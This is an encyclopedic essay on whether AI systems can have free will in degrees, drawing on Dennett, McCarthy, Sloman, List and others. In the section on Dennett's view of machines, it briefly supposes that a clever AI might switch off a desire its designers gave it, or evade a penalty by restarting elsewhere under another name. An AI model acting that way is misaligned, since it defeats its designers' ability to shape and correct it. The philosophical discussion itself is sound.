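# Degrees of Free Will in AI Systems

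## Free will as compatibilists understand it, and what it means to come in degrees

Free will is a kind of control over one's own actions, the kind people have in mind when they say that a choice was up to someone. Philosophers have disagreed since antiquity about what that control is and whether human beings have it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Free Will* (2002) adds that the degree to which people have it is a question for the human sciences. The American philosopher Daniel Dennett thought that free will comes in degrees, because he took it to be a set of evolved capacities for self-control, and some creatures have more of these than others.

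If Dennett was right, we can also ask whether some machines are freer than others or whether none of them are free. For example, a thermostat switches a heater on and off, while a chess program searches through possible moves and plays the best one it finds. A language-model agent, a text-generating AI model running in a loop with tools and a task, can work for hours on a piece of software.

### Determinism and the positions on free will

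Determinism is the thesis that the state of the world at one time, together with the laws of nature, fixes everything that happens afterwards. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Determinism* distinguishes this from fate, the idea that certain events will happen whatever anyone does, and from predictability. A deterministic world may be impossible for anyone inside it to predict, because small initial differences can grow into large ones. Parts of an indeterministic world, meanwhile, may be quite easy to predict.

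Compatibilists hold that free will can exist even if determinism is true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Compatibilism* (2004) sets out two arguments against this view. The first is that acting freely seems to require the ability to do otherwise, which nobody has if the past and the laws of nature leave only one possible future. The second is that acting freely also seems to require being the ultimate source of the act, but under determinism, conditions sufficient for the act existed before the agent was born. Some compatibilists deny that determinism takes away the ability to do otherwise, while others deny that freedom requires it. Libertarians (unrelated to the political doctrine) think that free will is incompatible with determinism but that people have it, so human choice must involve some indeterminism. Sceptics deny that anyone has free will. In a 2020 survey of philosophers,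 59 per cent of the 1,758 respondents to PhilPeople's *Free will* question accepted or leaned towards compatibilism, 19 per cent libertarianism and 11 per cent the view that there is no free will.

Machines can really only be compared by degree of freedom on compatibilist assumptions. Sceptics about free will hold that a thermostat and an adult human both have none. Libertarians require an open future, and nothing in an ordinary computer provides one, at least by design. Language models usually pick each word partly at random, but the random numbers typically come from a deterministic program, and a libertarian would hardly count a random pick as a choice anyway. In *Teleology and Degrees of Freedom* (2008), the philosopher of action Scott Sehon also suggests that libertarian accounts fit badly with degrees, because physically possible alternatives either exist or do not. This seems a little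 hasty, since a libertarian can say that one agent has more open alternatives than another, even if having at least one is all or nothing.

Compatibilism is a family of theories, and the oldest of them is not much use for machines. Thomas Hobbes held that a person is free when nothing stops him from doing what he wants. His successors added that someone "could have done otherwise" if she would have done otherwise had she wanted to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a counterexample. Danielle is psychologically incapable of wanting to touch a blond-haired dog. Her father offers her two puppies, one blond and one black, and she happily picks up the black one. She would have picked up the blond puppy had she wanted to, so she passes the test, even though she was plainly unable to pick it up. Even a thermostat passes if its target temperature counts as a want, because a thermostat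 that has just switched the heater on would have left it off had the target been lower.

Many later compatibilists therefore require more than an unobstructed want, such as the ability to recognise reasons and act on them. An agent can have more or less of such an ability, which is why free will can be said to come in degrees.

### Four claims about degrees

"Free will comes in degrees" can express at least four claims, and evidence for one may be poor evidence for the others.

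To say that free will comes in degrees can mean that some acts are freer than others. Sehon contrasts getting up for a glass of water, which is simply free, with falling from a building after a push, which is simply unfree, and finds that a smoker who desperately wants to quit but lights up anyway fits neither description. He asked a class of undergraduates about the smoker and about a person who eats twenty cookies because a genetic mutation causes ravenous hunger. In each case, 13 of the 18 students chose one of the three middle options on a five-option scale from "completely free" to "completely unfree". This is thin evidence, because the class was small, offering three middle options out of five encourages middle answers, and a student who was merely unsure might also choose one. The claim also has some theoretical support, since Kaiserman (2020), in *Reasons-sensitivity and degrees of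 free will*, proposes that an act is free to the extent that the agent, in acting, was sensitive to the reasons for and against it.

Free will can also come in degrees in the sense that some agents have more of the capacity than others. Sehon gives the example of his daughter, who could not control even the basic motions of her limbs as a newborn but was largely responsible for what she did at ten. He finds it almost silly to suppose that she became free at some magic moment in between. Differences between agents do not reduce to differences between acts, since an adult whose capacities are all intact may still sleepwalk. For AI, the comparison between agents matters more, because the question is what a system can do across many situations, and a single output is little evidence of that.

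A separate claim is that the word "free" has a vague boundary. Amaya argues in *“Free Will” is Vague* that there is no determinate answer to whether many borderline decisions are free. Amaya first argues that free will comes in degrees, then that it lacks a sharp boundary. These claims need separate arguments because a word can have a vague boundary without applying in degrees. In an example Sehon borrows from legal philosophy, a town ordinance bans vehicles from the park, and it is unclear whether the ban covers skateboards, but it doesn't follow that a bus is more of a vehicle than a car.

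Sehon concedes that we can hardly use intuitions alone to distinguish a property that truly comes in degrees from an all-or-nothing property with borderline cases. He favors degrees because people often respond to hard cases by reducing the blame instead of forcing a yes-or-no answer. For example, they blame a recovering alcoholic less for a binge if, through no fault of her own, everyone around her was drinking and pressing her to join in. This is good evidence that blame comes in degrees, but it supports degrees of freedom only if blame decreases because freedom does. One might equally say that the alcoholic chose freely in a situation where choosing well was hard.

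Finally, the claim that freedom comes in degrees may mean that freedom has several parts, each of which can vary. List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, says that an AI system's agency can be rich or narrow, its scope for choice wide or small, and its control over its actions more or less extensive. These need not rise and fall together. Hedden and Nebel (2024), in *Multidimensional Concepts and Disparate Scale Types*, describe many familiar concepts that work like this. For example, how democratic a country is depends on its elections, turnout, civil liberties and the independence of its courts. Saying that freedom has several parts does not settle whether they can be combined into one overall degree of freedom.

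### Orderings, scales, thresholds and partial orders

Suppose someone scores a thermostat 1, a chess program 2 and an adult human 10 for free will. The meaning of these numbers depends on the kind of scale. Hedden and Nebel classify scales according to which changes one can make to the numbers without losing information.

On an ordinal scale, only the order matters. Any renumbering that preserves it is equally good, so 1, 9 and 10 would serve as well as 1, 2 and 10, and it makes no sense to ask whether the chess program is closer to the thermostat or to the human. On an interval scale, distances are also meaningful. If *u* is a correct set of scores, the other correct sets are exactly those of the form *au* + *b*, where *a* is positive and *b* is any number. Fahrenheit, for example, is 1.8 times Celsius plus 32. A rise from 10 to 20 degrees Celsius is twice a rise from 10 to 15 in either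 unit, although 20 degrees is not "twice as hot" as 10. A ratio scale also has a true zero, so the only other correct sets are those of the form *au*. Height is measured on a ratio scale, so a two-metre man is twice as tall as a one-metre child in both metres and feet. "Freer" therefore needs only an ordering, while "twice as free" needs a ratio scale, and an argument for the first does not establish the second.

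A threshold is a minimum that something must reach for a word or a rule to apply, and any of these scales can have one. A fairground ride that admits only people above 1.4 metres sets a sharp threshold, even though height varies smoothly. One man can be balder than another, but the threshold for baldness is blurred, because no particular number of hairs marks where it begins. Criminal law uses thresholds too. *Moore on Degrees of Responsibility* (Kaiserman, 2023) discusses a man who killed a hitchhiker and was later found to have brain damage that substantially impaired his control of his emotions. Kaiserman thinks the fitting response lies somewhere between full blame and full excuse, though the law may require one verdict or the other.

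A threshold view of free will can accept differences of degree, since it requires a system to be above some minimum to be free but allows systems above that minimum to differ in how free they are. *Moral Bioenhancement and Free Will* takes a stricter view, treating political freedom as a matter of degree but freedom of the will as a threshold concept that does not admit of degrees.

Athletic ability adds a complication because it has several components. If one athlete is faster and stronger than another and has more stamina, she is the better athlete however one weighs the three. A sprinter and a marathon runner are harder to rank because each beats the other at something. They may not be equal, even if neither is more athletic than the other. A ranking in which some pairs can be compared and others cannot is called a partial order. The decathlon ranks all its competitors by converting times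 and distances into points, using tables that officials had to choose.

On the account of words like "athletic" that D'Ambrosio and Hedden (2023) give in *Multidimensional Adjectives*, a ranking can have either gaps of this kind or vagueness without the other. The parts of a concept may also come on different scales. How far ahead a system plans has a natural unit, hours, and a true zero, while how well it monitors itself may allow only comparisons of better and worse.

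### Freedom, intelligence, permission and responsibility

A more capable AI system is not necessarily freer. For example, a brilliant chemist might smoke against her own best judgement. She may understand nicotine better than her doctor does, and she is no less intelligent when she lights the next cigarette, but that act is less free than most of what she does that day.

People can give an AI agent permission to act unsupervised without changing its abilities to plan, weigh options and notice its own mistakes. For example, a company might require a person to approve every command that a language-model agent issues, and then drop the requirement. The agent could then do much more damage, but its abilities would be the same. Engineers often use the word "autonomy" for both the permission and the abilities, so calling an agent autonomous doesn't make clear which one is meant.

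Moral responsibility is harder to separate from free will, because many philosophers define free will as the kind of control that responsibility requires, and Dennett tied the two closely together. List separates them. He argues that great apes plausibly have free will, since they act on goals, choose between alternatives and control what they do, but that they largely lack the capacity for moral thought and so cannot bear moral responsibility. On this view, free will is necessary but not sufficient for responsibility. Finding that one AI system has more free will than another would therefore not settle whether anyone should blame either of them.

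### Five systems to compare

The thermostat is the simplest case. It measures one quantity, compares it with a target someone else set, and switches a heater on or off.

A chess program does much more than a thermostat. It generates its legal moves, the opponent's possible replies, its own answers to those, and so on to some depth. It then scores the resulting positions and plays the move that leads to the best score, assuming that the opponent also plays well. List attributes free will to neither machine, because he reserves it for systems whose behaviour makes clearly better sense when we treat them as agents making choices. We can instead describe a thermostat as a switch, and a chess program as a fixed rule that takes each position to the next. His verdict looks safe for the thermostat but less so for the chess program. List himself acknowledges in a note that if stating the rule requires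 mentioning the score the program maximises, the description arguably still relies on the language of choice.

A chatbot runs on a language model, a large neural network trained on text to predict what comes next. Given the text so far, the model assigns a probability to each possible next fragment of a word. The software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again until the reply is complete. The system then does nothing until the user writes again. Some philosophers infer from this passivity that such systems do not act on their own at all. List compares them to a hibernating animal, whose agency is dormant part of the time but no less real when it wakes.

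In a language-model agent, a surrounding program gives the same kind of model a task, a description of the available tools (a web search, say, or a command line) and a record of what has happened so far. The model produces text, some of which requests the use of a tool. The program carries out the request, adds the result to the record and calls the model again, until the model outputs a message that the task is done or the run reaches a limit on time or cost. Because the model can take in only so much text at once, long runs also need memory, such as summaries of earlier steps or notes in a file that the model can reread. The candidate for freedom is this whole arrangement, not the model by itself. List makes a similar point about computers in general, arguing that if there is free will, it belongs to the agent that the hardware and software together implement, much as it belongs to a person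 and not to the person's brain.

Of the five cases, only the adult human is counted as free by everyone except the sceptic, which makes it the natural standard for the others. Other systems can still surpass humans in some respects. A chess program examines more positions in a second than a grandmaster does in a lifetime, and a thermostat is not subject to weakness of will.

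## Dennett's account of how freedom grew by degrees

Dennett (1942–2024) defended much the same view of free will for forty years, from *Elbow Room* (1984) through *Freedom Evolves* (2003) to his late lectures. *Evolution Beyond Determinism* (Brincker, 2015) summarises free will on this view as the ability to anticipate outcomes and to control things flexibly in line with one's own preferences and deliberations. Living things gained this ability in many small steps, and each person has to gain much of it again while growing up. CAS-Group (2025) quotes Dennett's memoir, which describes free will as an achievement of people who have learned to control their many degrees of freedom.

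### Causation and control

A person who fires a bullet causes its path but cannot correct it afterward, so the bullet misses if the target steps aside. A guided missile obeys the same laws of physics, but it repeatedly measures where the target is and adjusts its course. Dennett (2019), in *Autonomy, Consciousness, and Freedom*, uses ballistic trajectories and remote control to argue that causation and control are different things. If he is right, a deterministic past can cause everything a person does without controlling her, because the past has no goal for her and cannot make corrections when she does something else.

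Under the rough definition in *Elbow Room*, A controls B if A can drive B into whichever of B's normal states A wants. Control in this sense comes in degrees, since A may be able to drive B into more or fewer of those states, and do so more or less reliably.

The definition also requires A to want something, and Dennett ascribed wants very liberally. He used the term "intentional stance" for explaining and predicting a system by ascribing beliefs, goals and choices to it. In an interview with Carroll (2020), *Daniel Dennett on Minds, Patterns, and the Scientific Image*, he was happy to treat a thermostat as a little agent with a single desire, to keep the room at a certain temperature, but he would not extend this treatment to tornadoes.

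Control can be local or remote. A person on the ground can pilot a drone by radio. Dennett asked Carroll to imagine moving all of the pilot's decisions into the drone itself. The drone might fly exactly the same route, and its movements would still have causes, but the control would now be on board. Dennett compared this to raising children. Parents steer a child for years and eventually have to "launch" her so that she steers herself. Both handovers can be gradual. Dennett pointed out that an ordinary drone already does a lot of its own controlling while the pilot flies it.

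### Degrees of freedom as opportunities for control

In engineering, a robot arm's degrees of freedom are the independent ways it can move. Dennett borrowed the term and defined a degree of freedom as an opportunity for control. For example, an engineer can lock the robot's wrist, let it swing loose, or steer it with a motor. Locking it, which Dennett called clamping, gives up some possible movements but leaves one fewer thing to control.

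A hot-air balloon pilot can readily control only one degree of freedom, up or down. Dennett (2018), in *Facing up to the hard question of consciousness*, notes that an experienced pilot who knows the winds can still steer through three dimensions by rising or sinking into winds that blow the right way. Dennett guessed that invertebrates' degrees of freedom might be limited to feeding, fighting, fleeing and mating, plus a few extras such as sleeping and exploring. Human beings have vastly more, mainly because they can think about almost anything and respond to the thought in almost any way.

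Having so many options creates a control problem. To concentrate on a task, people have to suppress thoughts about countless other things. They also limit their own future options. In Tufts Now's *Our Brains, Our Selves* (2020), Dennett gives the example of Ulysses, who had himself tied to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens without steering towards them. Dennett also tells a joke about a farmer who drops a quarter down an outhouse hole and throws a five-dollar bill in after it, because he would never climb down there for just a quarter.

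Dennett thought that nobody inside the head does the controlling. He compared the brain to a set of linked electrical generators. Each one keeps an inaccurate frequency, but together they hold a steadier frequency than any of them could alone, as if a single governor were regulating them all. In the brain, on his account, competing processes win and lose temporary control in a similar way, and the self is the pattern that results. So the lack of a central decision-maker in a computer system does not count against its having self-control.

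Dennett told Carroll that "a pretty good scale" for agents would be how many degrees of freedom are available for control. He put even young children in the billions. But this can hardly be the whole scale, since Dennett did not think young children were responsible agents yet. They lack the skill to manage their options. It is also unclear how to count degrees of freedom. A robot arm has a definite number of joints, but thinking about breakfast and thinking about toast could count as one degree of freedom or two.

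### Avoidance in a deterministic world

Dennett thought many people were mistaken to feel that determinism makes whatever happens inevitable, and in *Freedom Evolves* he used the Game of Life to show why. The mathematician John Conway invented the game, which has no players and runs on a grid of square cells, each either on or off. Every cell has eight neighbours. According to Book Excerptise's *Freedom Evolves*, a cell that is on goes off at the next step if fewer than two or more than three of its neighbours are on, and a cell that is off comes on if exactly three of its neighbours are on. All other cells stay as they are, so each state of the grid completely determines the next.

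Even so, people who watch the grid soon stop talking about cells and start talking about gliders and eaters. A glider is a small pattern that reappears one cell further along a diagonal every four steps. An eater is a pattern that can destroy a glider in four steps and then return to its original shape. These descriptions leave out most of the detail, but people can still use them to predict what will happen.

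Tehom (2011) reconstructs the next part of the argument. A stray glider can wreck a delicate pattern, so builders sometimes protect such patterns by placing blocks in the way. So far, only the builder is avoiding harm. But Life patterns can form a universal computer, so a large enough pattern can carry out any computation. Someone could therefore build a pattern that detects approaching gliders and moves or shields itself in time. The grid would then contain patterns that avoid harm, some better than others, even though each step is determined by the one before.

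Dennett concluded that determinism does not make everything inevitable, because "inevitable" means unavoidable and some things can be avoided even if determinism is true. In *Pulling Our Own Strings*, a Reason interview about *Freedom Evolves*, he describes a baseball flying at your head. It was going to hit you until you saw it and ducked. Under determinism, unlike fate, what happens can depend on what you do. He thought the capacity to avoid things had been growing for billions of years.

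An incompatibilist can accept all of this and still object that, given that exact arrangement of cells, the pattern on the grid had to avoid the glider. Dennett agreed. According to Brincker, he thought people have real options from their own limited point of view, and doubted that anyone should care about being able to do otherwise in microscopically identical circumstances, since nobody could ever detect such an ability. The Game of Life therefore shows that avoidance can exist and improve in a deterministic world, but a further argument is needed to show that avoidance is what people want from free will.

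Dennett also told Reason that we have more freedom if determinism is true. Someone who has to cross a field in a thunderstorm is better off if lightning follows a pattern, because she can time her run. But she benefits only if she can predict the lightning. Determinism does not guarantee that she can, and she could still do so if the lightning were slightly random.

### Four kinds of creature

Control requires a goal, and early in the history of life nothing had goals. Brincker quotes Dennett's claim in *Elbow Room* that interests began with the first things that could take rudimentary steps to defend them. Simple organisms that kept themselves in working order left more copies than others did. Over time, more and more things could be good or bad for these organisms, whereas the temperature a thermostat maintains matters only to someone else.

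Dennett then arranged creatures into what he called the Tower of Generate-and-Test, according to how they produce possible behaviours and weed out the bad ones. In *The Role of Language in Intelligence*, Dennett (1994) describes four storeys and admits that the scheme is outrageously oversimplified. Godfrey-Smith (2025), in *Towers and Trees*, traces the tower's development through *Darwin's Dangerous Idea* (1995) and *Kinds of Minds* (1996). Poisonous berries can illustrate how the scheme works.

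Darwinian creatures are on the ground floor. Their genes vary blindly, and bad designs die out. If red berries are poisonous, animals that happen to dislike them survive, and after many generations the species avoids them. But no individual can learn anything about berries, so if the blue ones become poisonous too, many animals will die before the species adapts.

Skinnerian creatures, which Dennett named after the psychologist B. F. Skinner, can also learn by trial and error. For example, one that feels ill after eating a blue berry avoids blue berries from then on. Such a creature can avoid dangers its ancestors never met, as long as its first mistake does not kill it.

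Popperian creatures can test an action before performing it. The philosopher Karl Popper said that this "permits our hypotheses to die in our stead". The animal needs an inner store of information about how the world works, good enough that the actions it favours would usually turn out well. The store need not be a replica of the world. A Popperian creature that sees a dead bird beside some berries may decide not to eat any, and so avoid a mistake it has never made.

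Gregorian creatures, which Dennett named after the psychologist Richard Gregory, also use tools that others have designed. A pair of scissors makes its owner slightly cleverer, because somebody else has already solved the problem of cutting. Words are the most important of these tools. A person can refuse the berries because she has read that they are poisonous, even if everyone who ever ate one died long before she was born.

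Each kind of creature is a subset of the one below, so a Popperian creature can also learn by trial and error and has evolved instincts. The tower therefore ranks creatures in four levels, but Dennett gave no measure of the distance between them. The nesting also reflects how animals evolved, and machines need not follow it. A traditional chess program tests moves before playing them, like a Popperian creature, but it can lose the same way repeatedly without learning from it.

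Dennett applied a similar distinction to machines. He told Reason about the AI theorist Gary Drescher, who distinguished situation-action machines from choice machines. A situation-action machine has a list of rules of the form "in situation X, do A". A choice machine predicts the probable outcome of each of several actions and picks one according to how much it values the outcomes. Dennett said that both are machines but that the choice machine is "much more free than the other". A thermostat is a situation-action machine under this classification, and a chess program is a choice machine, though only within chess.

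It can be hard to tell from behaviour which kind of control a creature has. Beavers, for example, build dams that might seem planned by apparently following a routine that the sound of running water triggers. When the researcher Wilsson played recordings of running water through loudspeakers, the beavers plastered the loudspeakers with mud. The routine works well as long as such sounds come from leaks. Dennett concluded that one learns more about an animal's control by confronting it with abnormal obstacles than by admiring what it builds.

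Dennett's account of the tower gives less detail on how creatures got from one storey to the next. The philosopher Hayley Clatterbuck objected that it is not obvious how adjusting existing traits could produce human behaviour that seems discontinuous with that of closely related species. Dennett (2019) conceded that he had skimped on these transitions and sketched how they might have happened, but he did not offer a tested theory. His claim that freedom grew gradually is therefore less secure than his claim that it comes in several grades.

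### What language and reasons add

Animals often behave sensibly for reasons they know nothing about. Some gazelles make high, strenuous leaps while running from lions, and the lions tend to chase others. Dennett told Carroll that the leaps show the lion how hard the gazelle would be to catch, but neither animal has to understand this. Natural selection is enough to establish the pattern. He called such reasons free-floating rationales. A frog likewise has opportunities and makes fairly good use of them, but it shows no sign of being able to think about them as opportunities.

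People can put an option into words, remember it, compare it with another and ask someone else for advice. They also have to explain their actions to each other. Dennett called this practice of asking for and giving reasons "the space of reasons", a phrase he took from the philosopher Wilfrid Sellars. Human beings, unlike bears, are supposed to be open to persuasion, and Dennett thought that this was the basis of responsibility. In his favourite illustration, the AI pioneer John McCarthy asked his four-year-old daughter to do something, and she answered, "I can, but I won't."

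Language may also change what a mind can imagine. Dennett asked people to imagine climbing a rope with a wastebasket over their heads, which most find easy. A captive chimpanzee knows both objects, but he suspected that it could not combine them in its imagination because it has never learned to prompt itself with words. He had no experiment to show this, and he admitted to Carroll that he was taking a risky position by giving language such a large role in consciousness. Carroll mentioned that the psychologist Steven Pinker gives language no role in consciousness.

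Culture also adds to human freedom because people inherit other people's solutions. Almost anyone today can understand ideas that no genius of their grandparents' generation could have thought of. On Dennett's account, this freedom has therefore kept growing, though genetic change has contributed little.

### Why this freedom is vulnerable

If free will consists of local control, a person can lose it to somebody else. The writer Sam Harris, a critic of free will, said that a puppet is free as long as he loves his strings. In his Amherst lecture, *Autonomy, Consciousness, and Freedom*, Dennett agreed, but added that loving your strings involves protecting them from anyone who would turn you into a puppet, which requires keeping your thinking private. A buyer who reveals the highest price she would pay will probably end up paying it, although nobody forces her to. Dennett thought that philosophers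 had inflated this sensible wish for privacy into a desire for absolute unpredictability, which free will does not require. The title of his 2020 lecture, *Herding Cats and Free Will Inflation*, refers to this inflation.

He also believed that people could lose self-control by ceasing to believe in it. In a story he told Carroll, a neurosurgeon implants a device to treat a man's obsessive-compulsive disorder and tells him, falsely, that her team will monitor him and step in whenever he is about to do something terrible. Reassured, the man grows careless, makes bad decisions and ends up in court. Dennett accused scientists of doing the same kind of harm when they tell the public that free will is an illusion. But Dennett stipulated that the man becomes careless, so the story is not evidence that real people would. The man also believes that someone will stop him from doing terrible things,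 which free will sceptics do not promise.

### Whether control adds up to freedom

Some critics accept Dennett's history of control but deny that it is a history of freedom. *Dan Dennett and Sean Carroll on illusions, consciousness, free will* (2020), a post on the biologist Jerry Coyne's blog Why Evolution Is True, argues that people weigh things up to different degrees before they act, but that none of this is choice and all of it could be called "neural coercion". The philosopher Gregg Caruso objected similarly, in an exchange quoted in Philosophics' *Moral Responsibility*, that what people do ultimately results from factors beyond their control.

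Dennett replied that your own brain processes can't coerce you, because coercion involves something that overrules you and they are in no position to do that. In a reply to the philosopher Andrea Lavazza, he argued that these processes are parts of you, and that they seem like outsiders only if you picture the self as a tiny observer trapped in a control room. He addressed the complaint that nobody chooses their starting point in the Reason interview, where he said that our responsibility for our values is neither absolute nor zero. Nobody picks their parents or their kindergarten teacher, but people take on more responsibility as they mature.

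Dennett also rejected the idea that a whole cannot be freer than its parts. Every mammal seems to have a mammal for a mother, yet mammals did not always exist. Brincker quotes his advice to "quell our desire to draw lines" and accept that gradual changes eventually produced undeniable mammals. Dennett thought free agents could have arisen from unfree ancestors in the same way.

Dennett's gradual account is a good answer to anyone who asks which creature was the first to be free. It is less effective against Coyne, who objects that freedom doesn't consist of control. If Coyne is right, no amount of control adds up to freedom. Dennett's history therefore supports degrees of freedom only for those who already agree that freedom consists of control, which is roughly what compatibilists of his kind believe. His critics could still use his scale to measure self-control.

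Brincker is a more sympathetic critic. She agrees with Dennett that freedom evolved gradually and that nature is full of borderline cases, but she finds a tension between this history and the models he uses to picture determinism. In the history, it matters what organisms can perceive from their limited viewpoints, and the boundaries they draw have real effects. Models such as the Game of Life instead build the world from tiny, sharply defined parts that obey fixed laws and determine everything else. She suspects that these toy worlds make determinism look more natural than it is, and suggests that there may be no bottom level, only interactions. If so, Dennett would need to revise his metaphysics but could keep his comparisons between a frog, a chimpanzee and a person.

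### Graded capacities and the Moral Agents Club

Dennett treated capacities as matters of degree but set a threshold for responsibility, which he described as membership in a Moral Agents Club. He told Carroll that a member must be grown-up enough to manage her important options when it matters, and able to foresee where different actions would lead and choose accordingly. Why Evolution Is True's *Short take on a book* (2021) adds that members have had a proper upbringing and respond to reasons. A bear that kills a tourist has not committed murder, because it is not a member.

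Societies decide who counts as morally responsible. The talk abstract in CMU Humanists' *Carl Sagan Fest, featuring Daniel Dennett* (2018) describes moral responsibility as a status that culture has produced and maintains, like ownership or money, and that is no less real for that. Dennett told Carroll that free will has no metaphysical bright line but many legal ones, which people keep renegotiating. He also acknowledged that we cannot tell whether some people are fully responsible adults. The law may exempt these people or reduce their responsibility, so even this status is not always all or nothing.

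A society can misjudge who is capable of responsibility. In nineteenth-century England, a married woman generally could not make contracts in her own name, although marriage had not changed her capacity for self-control. Being treated as responsible is therefore weak evidence that someone has that capacity, and not being treated as responsible is even weaker evidence that they lack it. Dennett's view implies that how much self-control a machine has and whether anyone should treat it as responsible are separate questions.

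He could sound less gradualist about human beings. *Freedom Evolves* describes human freedom as "distinct from all other biological conditions" and found in only one species. In a review reproduced by Book Excerptise, the philosopher John Gray accused Dennett of salvaging a Christian belief in human uniqueness and giving it a scientific foundation. But an idea's religious origin does not make it false, and Dennett believed humans were unique because only they have language. Also, if humans have orders of magnitude more options than bears, the difference is still one of degree, even if nothing alive today falls in between.

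### What Dennett said about machines

Dennett thought that people were machines made of smaller machines, so he never thought that being a machine ruled out free will. In his 2019 essay "What Can We Do?", which Wired adapted as *Will AI Achieve Consciousness?* (Dennett, 2019), he wrote that artificial agents could in principle be as autonomous as any person. But he denied that the AI of the time was an agent, because it could not be moved by reasons or reflect on its own thinking and goals. For example, he compared IBM's Watson, which had beaten human champions at the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, to a part of a brain rather than a mind.

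In 2020 Dennett told Tufts Now that deep learning was not producing reflective agents, and that conscious AI would not arrive even within fifty years. He was describing systems that did not work in a loop with tools and memory, as language-model agents do. Such an agent can revise its plan when a user points out a flaw, so his description does not obviously fit it. He might have replied that the agent only imitates people who respond to reasons.

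Dennett used a drone to explain how a machine could become freer. He told Carroll that once all the control was on board, the drone's makers should stop reprogramming it between missions and start giving it information and suggestions. For that, the drone would need a language, which it should learn by negotiating with people. It would then have moved from remote control to local control, and from there into the space of reasons.

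Even a machine with all these abilities might not qualify for the Moral Agents Club. Dennett once challenged his students to specify a robot that could sign a binding contract on its own behalf. He thought robots were too invulnerable to make a credible promise. Prison would hardly inconvenience an AI, and dismantling it would not kill it if someone had kept a copy. Designers could give it a desire to roam, but a clever AI might find a way to switch that desire off.

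This argument concerns punishment and gives no reason to think that the robot lacks self-control. A machine may also have more to lose than the argument implies. An AI pursuing a long project could suffer a real penalty if a court took away its money, its access to computers or its right to make further contracts. The penalty would work only if the AI cared about the project and could not start again elsewhere under another name.

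Dennett did not want anyone to build such agents. He wanted "tools, not colleagues", and argued that autonomous machines would be dangerous for the same reason that people are. By 2023 he was more worried about machines that merely seem to be people. Daily Nous' *Dennett on AI* quotes his essay in The Atlantic, which calls these "counterfeit people" a threat to human freedom and urges governments to outlaw making them or passing them on. Wadler (2023), in *The Problem with Counterfeit People*, quotes his warning that whoever owns such systems could control us by capturing our attention and exploiting our fears. The owners could do this even if the systems had no free will.

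## Proposals to attribute levels of free will to machines

In *Free Will, Even for Robots*, John McCarthy (2000) wrote that free will "is not an all-or-nothing thing". He thought that a car has none, a chess program has a minimal kind and a human being has a lot. McCarthy was a compatibilist, but he mainly wanted to know which kinds of free will would make a robot more useful. He expected that an AI system as intelligent as a person would need almost as much free will as a person has, even to be a good servant.

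### McCarthy on having choices and knowing about them

McCarthy thought that free will has an external aspect and an introspective one. The external aspect is the set of results *x* that an agent *P* can achieve in a situation *s*, which he wrote as Poss(*P*, *s*) = {*x* | Can(*P*, *x*, *s*)}. The introspective aspect is the agent's knowledge of this set.

A chess program scores its many possible moves one by one but represents little about them as a set. A human player can also notice that a position is "cramped", meaning that it offers few moves that aren't disastrous, and may try to cramp the opponent for that reason alone. McCarthy wanted robots to be able to reason about their options in this way. A robot might conclude that it has too few options and take steps to have more next time, much as a student might learn to program to have a wider choice of jobs.

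He also had to explain how a deterministic machine can do something that it is certain not to do. He imagined disconnecting the machine's outputs and setting them by hand, then asked whether any sequence of outputs would produce the result. In a simplified version of his example, a counter starts at 0 and adds whatever numbers a machine sends it. The machine's rules make it send a 2 first, and the counter never goes down, so the counter will never show 1. It would have shown 1 if the machine had sent a 1, so the machine can make the counter show 1 even though it won't. A second machine that can only add to the same total cannot make the counter show 1, because the first machine's 2 brings the total to at least 2 whatever the second machine sends.

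What an agent can do on this definition depends on where we disconnect it. If we disconnect a person at the joints, she can jump over a building, because some sequence of joint movements would carry her over. If we disconnect her at the nerves, she can't, because her muscles aren't strong enough, but she can still ride a unicycle without having learned. We have to disconnect her at an imaginary "organ of will" that makes the decisions to conclude that she can't phone the President's private line because she doesn't know the number. McCarthy thought that all of these senses of "can" were useful and that none was best. Similarly, a language-model agent facing a login page can type the right password in the sense that some string of characters would work, but can't in the sense that it doesn't know which. Anyone who compares machines by what they can do has to choose one sense and apply it to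 all of them.

McCarthy's reason for saying that a car has no free will was that, unlike the chess program, it doesn't consider alternatives. The external aspect doesn't explain why the car lacks free will, since some sequence of wheel movements would take it to Paris. *Simple Deterministic Free Will* (McCarthy, 2005) turned his reason into a definition, under which a system has simple free will if it chooses by comparing the consequences of alternative actions, as Drescher's choice machines do. Chess programs meet this definition, but McCarthy thought that almost no animals do, although he allowed that apes might.

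He suggested an experiment to find out. An ape moves a lever left or right to push a prize off a shelf. The prize then bounces off six baffles and lands with either the ape or a rival. Each baffle has two settings, so there are 64 arrangements. An ape could memorise the right response to each arrangement it had seen, without foresight. But if it trained on 32 arrangements and then succeeded on the other 32 without further trial and error, it would probably be predicting the bounces.

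Under McCarthy's definition, two programs can play a game identically and differ in free will. Noughts and crosses has so few positions that a programmer can store the right move for each one in a table. A program that looks up its moves has no free will in this sense, while one that compares the consequences of its moves does. The definition is therefore hard to apply to language models, because a model might work through the options before answering or produce a memorised answer, and the text may look the same.

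McCarthy's definition also strangely implies that becoming more skilled can reduce free will, because, as he noted, practice often replaces deliberate comparison with automatic reaction. A grandmaster who plays a familiar opening by habit would exercise less free will than a beginner who agonises over every move, yet few people would say that the grandmaster's moves are less up to her. McCarthy seems to have defined deliberation, which is part of freedom but often isn't necessary for it.

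In the same paper McCarthy formally defined "at least as free as" as a relation between situations rather than agents. One situation is at least as free as another if every result that can be achieved by a single action in the second can also be achieved by a single action in the first. He gave the example of someone who would have more choice of what to read and where to travel after escaping from Cuba. The definition produces a partial order, because someone who moves from a village to a city may gain theatres but lose mountain walks. It also can't be used to compare how free two agents are in the sense that concerned Dennett, since someone who leaves prison moves to a freer situation without gaining any self-control.

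### Sloman's list of design differences

In *How to dispose of the free will issue*, the philosopher and AI researcher Aaron Sloman (1993) argued that the question of whether a system is free rests on a mistake. In his view, possible designs differ in many ways that relate to what people mean by freedom, and no single difference separates free systems from unfree ones. Once we have described these differences, he argued, no further question about freedom remains. A long posting with the same title had appeared in AIList Digest (1988), an email newsletter for AI researchers, during a debate about free will.

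Most of Sloman's differences concern motives. Some agents can hold several motives at once and compare them, while others have no mechanism for this. Some derive every motive from one top-level goal, such as winning a game, while others have independent sources of motivation, such as thirst, curiosity and political ambition. An agent's sources of motivation may change with experience or stay fixed for life. Some agents can examine and deliberately revise whatever produces their motives, while in others such changes occur only as side effects. Agents also differ in whether the approval and disapproval of others can change what they want.

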